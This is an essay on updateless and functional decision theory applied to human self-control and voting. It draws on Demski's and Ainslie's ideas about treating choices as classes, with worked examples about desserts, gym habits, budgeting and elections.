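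A saver has much the same timing problem. A budget she sets before she knows what things cost will be a bad one, but if she waits until she is in the shop, she will set it to favor buying the doodad.

Martín Soto, who worked on these questions with Demski, argues that no clever design will solve the problem. In a LessWrong essay dated February 8, 2024, he describes a trade-off between learning and strategy. Learning the digit of pi may help you in many ways, but if you let it change what you do, you lose the benefits of having been the kind of agent who pays.

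An agent can't stay updateless by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. It can be updateless about some facts and not others, but Soto doesn't expect a simple rule for deciding which.

Demski uses the game of Chicken to show how badly this can go. Each player wants to be aggressive while the other backs down, and both suffer most if neither backs down. A player who waits to see what her opponent does can be forced to back down, so each has a reason to commit to aggression early, before she has thought enough to find a reason not to. If both commit, they get the worst outcome. Each has followed the policy that looked best from her prior, though she might have done better by thinking a little longer.

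The saver isn't in a race of this kind, because no shopkeeper is simulating her and she loses nothing by finding out in March that her January rule was too strict. Her difficulty is that in the shop, she may not be able to tell whether she has learned something new about what she needs or just wants the item.

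## When does the advice help people, and which class should they choose?

The saver's difficulty in the shop comes from wanting different things at different times. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, based his account of willpower on this fact in *Breakdown of Will*. Demski presented Ainslie's account in *Two Coordination Styles*, which he wrote within months of the post about classes and linked to that post.

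Ainslie gives evidence that easy pleasures consistently become more tempting as they get nearer. For example, you set an alarm at night because you want to get more done, but in the morning you would rather turn it off and sleep.

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the class matters. Suppose sleeping in is worth 6 points to you at once, getting up is worth 10 points a day later, and a reward's pull on you is its size divided by one plus the number of days you wait for it. The day before, sleeping in has a pull of 6/2 = 3 and getting up has a pull of 10/3, or about 3.3, so you set the alarm. In the morning the figures are 6 and 5, so you turn it off. But if you see yourself as choosing for four mornings at once, sleeping in has a total pull of 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 and getting up has 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.8. You get up, because only the first of the four lie-ins is close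 enough to have more pull than getting up.

### Treaties with yourself

Ainslie treats the wants you have at different times as parties to a negotiation and calls them "interests." In this account, you have willpower when these interests successfully coordinate through bright-line rules such as "no dessert." If you break the rule today, you have less reason to trust yourself to keep any rule tomorrow, and that loss is large enough to outweigh almost any single temptation. Demski points out that the prospect of this loss deters only someone who sees the action as one of a class, because a person who sees tonight's dessert as an isolated event has no reason to think that eating it puts anything else at risk.

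The rules have to be simple, which Demski explains by analogy with bargaining over land. Two neighbors can settle on a river as their border because neither can ask for a little more without inviting the other to do the same. An open field has no obvious place to draw the border. "No dessert" sets a clear limit, as the river does, but "no dessert unless it's an unusually good one" leaves no obvious place to stop making exceptions. People still find ways around even the simplest rules, usually by declaring a special occasion.

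This is a problem for the very wise saver, who buys a doodad only if it is the best of about nine. Her standard is better in theory than a flat ban, but she can argue with herself about it every time she considers buying one.

The threat also has drawbacks. It has to be credible, and a bigger threat gives a stronger incentive, so some people punish themselves for lapses by feeling awful or giving up other pleasures. One commenter noticed that someone whose rules have already collapsed can't get too good at recovering, because an easy recovery would make the next collapse less frightening.

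Demski calls this style of coordination "treaties" and contrasts it with "fusion," in which a person drops the bright lines and weighs all the circumstances of each case. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, seems to favor something like fusion. Demski had the impression that people who manage fusion get more done, but found it hard to see how it could work if Ainslie was even roughly right.

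Demski also suggests applying the reasoning about classes a second time, to the class of all occasions on which you interpret your own rules, whether they concern desserts or doodads. If you bend a rule to suit yourself today, you will bend it tomorrow for the same reason, so you are choosing between always bending your rules and never bending them. If you never bend them, you can safely consider every detail.

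It's a clever answer, but a person could easily believe she had achieved fusion when she had only become better at making excuses. She would say that she had considered all the circumstances in either case, so her bank balance would be better evidence than her own account.

### One decision for every similar occasion

*TDT for Humans*, day 19 of the thirty-part series Hammertime, turns timeless decision theory (TDT) into a rule for daily life. Whenever you make a decision, you commit yourself to making the same one in all conceptually similar future situations. You then weigh it as if you were about to collect the long-term rewards of making it repeatedly. The background reading is an account by someone who lost 100 pounds using TDT. A truly updateless agent would need to decide only once.

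The writer then raises three objections to using the rule as it stands. The first is that people act on different motives at different times, such as hunger, friendship or curiosity, and a decision made under one motive doesn't bind them under another. Motives are also hard to predict. On a 13-hour flight, the writer ran out of comedies, watched a full season of *Game of Thrones*, and was in a nasty mood for a day afterwards. A vow made before that flight might have meant little after it. Ainslie starts from much the same fact but concludes that people need rules to coordinate their motives.

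The second objection is that people redraw which situations count as similar when they want to escape an earlier commitment, which the writer calls "conceptual gerrymandering." Stating the boundary clearly helps, but life has too many variables for anyone to list the ones that matter. Honest learning also makes the boundary hard to keep, since an article can teach you to notice differences between situations that used to look alike.

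The third is that every action changes you. It strengthens some habits, lets others fade, and makes you less averse to doing the same kind of thing again, whether or not you approve of the change. So you will be a slightly different person when you face the next choice. This weakens the claim that a single procedure settles both choices, but it strengthens the causal reason to choose carefully.

Demski's solution is to act as if each decision earned you only 10% of the value of making it indefinitely. The figure comes from a model of habits in which the first trip to the gym takes 100 units of willpower, the second 90, the third 80, and so on until the eleventh takes none. (The total is 550 units, though the post gives 500.) After ten trips you will have gone in many different moods, so going will have had to satisfy most of your motives. You will also have gone when tired and rested, in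 rain and sunshine, so it will be hard to argue that a drizzly Tuesday when you're slightly tired is a new kind of situation.

Demski doesn't think the exact number matters, and for large prizes it doesn't. In the earlier gym example, a tenth of the prize is still a hundred times the downside of going today. One commenter thought their own figure was closer to 1%, but 1% of the prize would still be ten times the downside.

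Another commenter wanted to drop the talk of commitment. They suggested noticing that you *already will* make the same decision in all similar situations, and weighing the pros and cons of that. When you decide whether to eat an extra fry, you would count all the extra fries you will eat in similar situations. This takes less willpower than a vow, but your prediction that you will make the same decision each time can be wrong.

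The writer almost agreed, but then pointed out that the present case is unusual because you are thinking about it. Dieters consciously decide what to do only a small fraction of the times they eat. If you stop to think about one snack in five, perfect consistency in those decisions still leaves the other four to habit. So the class you control may be much smaller than "times I eat."

A third commenter warned that the approach can become "psychologically crushing." If you take missing the gym once as proof that you are the kind of person who doesn't go, you can start a spiral of shame that makes the next trip harder. The commenter thought that many people should first learn to treat a missed trip as just one missed trip. They also proposed a more accurate claim, that deciding something today makes you *more likely* to decide the same way in similar cases later.

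That correction seems right, and it fits the 10% rule better than the original one. The evidence on both sides consists of people's reports about themselves. Together, these reports suggest that the advice suits someone who forgives herself too easily for small exceptions, but could leave someone worse off if she already treats every lapse as proof of a flaw in her character.

### How wide should the class be?

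As an invented example, suppose a man is offered pie at a holiday dinner. A dessert gives him 10 points of pleasure on a holiday and 2 points on any other day. Eating *n* desserts in a year does *n*²/100 points of harm to his health, so the harm grows faster than the number of desserts. He can place the pie in any of several classes, and for each class he calculates the pleasure minus the harm of eating every dessert in it and no others.

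| Class | Desserts a year | Pleasure | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This dessert | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | +9.99 |
| Desserts on holidays | 10 | 100 | 1 | +99 |
| Desserts on weekends and holidays | 110 | 300 | 121 | +179 |
| All desserts | 365 | 810 | 1,332 | −522 |

He should eat the pie if he uses any of the first three classes but refuse it if he uses the last, even though the pie is the same. The advice to respond to the class is therefore incomplete until he knows which class to use. If he wants the pie, he will tend to choose a class that justifies eating it.

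But he is using the class both to decide which desserts to add up and to decide which to treat alike. For adding up, he needs the widest class, because the harm depends on how many desserts he eats in total. "It's only one slice" fails as an argument because it leaves the other slices out of the sum. For deciding which desserts to treat alike, the widest class works badly, since "never" scores zero and "weekends and holidays" scores 179. He does best by counting all his desserts and then looking for a rule that separates them by something he can't dispute, such as the date.

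He can also test a proposed exception by asking how often he could use the same excuse. "It's a public holiday" applies on ten days a year, while "I've had a hard day" might apply on two hundred.

Forecasters have a similar problem when they take the outside view, such as when they predict that a project will finish late because most projects like it do. Demski describes this too as treating a case as an instance of a class, and recommends trying it first against almost any bias, at least until you have a more specific remedy. One reader objected that you need to understand a case in detail before you can put it in the right reference class, so the outside view always relies on the inside view at that step.

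Forecasting and choosing call for different classes. A forecaster wants past cases that turned out the way this one will. If the man had seconds at eight of his last ten dinners at his mother's house, he can reasonably predict that he'll have seconds tonight, and those ten dinners may be a better class for this prediction than all the desserts of his life. But when he is deciding whether to have seconds, he shouldn't treat the 80% as settled, because his decision helps determine it. And when he chooses a policy, he has to count desserts that add to the same harm, even if they have nothing else in common with tonight's.

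Formal decision theory has a version of this difficulty too. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* describes an agent that treats its problem as one in an infinite sequence. In each round, the agent calculates how well each strategy on a fixed list would have done on average so far, and it switches only if another strategy beats its current one by a set margin. If early mistakes eventually stop mattering and the averages settle, the agent eventually does about as well as the best strategy on its list.

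Suppose Omega repeats the counterfactual mugging with each digit of pi in turn, asking for the $100 whenever the digit is even. About half the digits are even, so a paying agent again averages about $4,950 a round over the whole sequence, while a refusing agent gets nothing. If the sequence contains only the even digits, the paying agent loses $100 every time, so refusing is best. The agent faces exactly the same situation in both cases, but the best answer depends on which sequence the situation belongs to.

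The post compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior, and offers only the rule of thumb that the agent should pick the broader sequence unless it has information to the contrary. An agent may be able to do well on several sequences at once if none of them contains another. When one does contain another, as the full sequence contains the even digits and all desserts include holiday desserts, the agent has to know which one to use.

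The rule of thumb is sensible for the man with the pie, provided he adds up results across the broad class. In the formal version, a strategy can still respond differently in different rounds, as any policy can. But if one early decision matters forever, an agent that looks only at long-run averages will ignore its lasting effect. This weakness of the method also affects people. A person shouldn't decide whether to have a child by asking what works best on average over a long run of similar decisions, because there won't be a long run.

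### Do other people belong to the class?

The classes so far have contained only one person's decisions, but a class might also include other people's, and voting is the usual example. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky imagines an election that Kang loses to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. According to causal decision theory, one more vote for Kang would not have changed the result. The theory also has the odd consequence that if Kang wins by 8,001 to 8,000, each of the 8,001 can say that she swung the election, but if Kang wins by 8,003 to 8,000, nobody can.

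Suppose instead that 900 other people use a procedure sufficiently similar to yours to decide whether to vote. Yudkowsky argues that you should imagine all these decisions changing together, like the displays of the calculators in Paris and Tokyo. If all 901 of you had been planning to stay home and would have voted for Kang, voting would have given Kang 51,121 votes and the election. A causal decision theorist can reply, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, that she is imagining a change in one physical act, not in a procedure.

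Even if you accept the argument, it's hard to find 900 people whose decisions would move with yours. Supporting the same candidate isn't enough to put someone in your class. A supporter who votes out of habit, or because her sister is driving her to the polls, won't stay home just because your reasoning led you to. The people most likely to move with you are those who are also asking whether voting is worth the trouble, and some of them support Kodos. If the 900 are evenly split, their votes cancel out, and your decision changes the margin by only your own vote.

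The link can also be partial. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. Nobody in this case runs your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes.

Demski replied that there could still be a weak connection. Perhaps you are Scottish, and 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale that helps explain your choice. If you had chosen differently, those 10% might have too, though that may not be enough to change the prediction. A weak connection may not be enough in the election either. If only 10% of the 900 join you, Kang gains 91 votes and still loses by 522. To win, Kang would need at least 613 of them, more than two thirds, to join you.

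MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about who is running the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the minus sign means the same thing abroad, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, they differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical objects, and that what they compute depends on how somebody chooses to read them. If so, whether a predictor has run your algorithm also depends on how somebody chooses to read the predictor, and FDT gives no definite advice.

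One commenter answered that the calculators are *isomorphic*, meaning that you can translate every result of one into a result of the other, and that this is enough. If you say "two-box" and your simulation says "deux boîtes," the relevant translation is the one that affects how much money you get. You and the simulation may also differ in weight and speed, but those differences don't affect the payout.

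This answers the calculator example well, but MacAskill had already raised a harder case. With enough freedom in the translation, some process in the US economy might happen to match your algorithm too. You would then have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice of boxes. Demski agreed that a satisfactory theory mustn't allow this, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

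Demski's best reply is that a Bayesian already accepts something similar about probabilities. Two reasonable people can start from different priors, and no fact about the world makes one of them correct. An agent's view of what depends on its choice could be subjective in the same way, as part of its model of the problem. He admitted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. He added that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations are running needs facts about computation, whatever they think of FDT.

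The reply keeps the theory usable, but two voters could then disagree about whether their neighbors' choices vary with their own and have no way to settle it. The saver can mostly avoid this problem. Her purchase today affects her habits, her bank balance and her confidence in her own rules, so she has causal reasons to think about next week's purchases even if no two of her decisions come from the same algorithm. The voter who casts a secret ballot and tells nobody has no such causal reasons.
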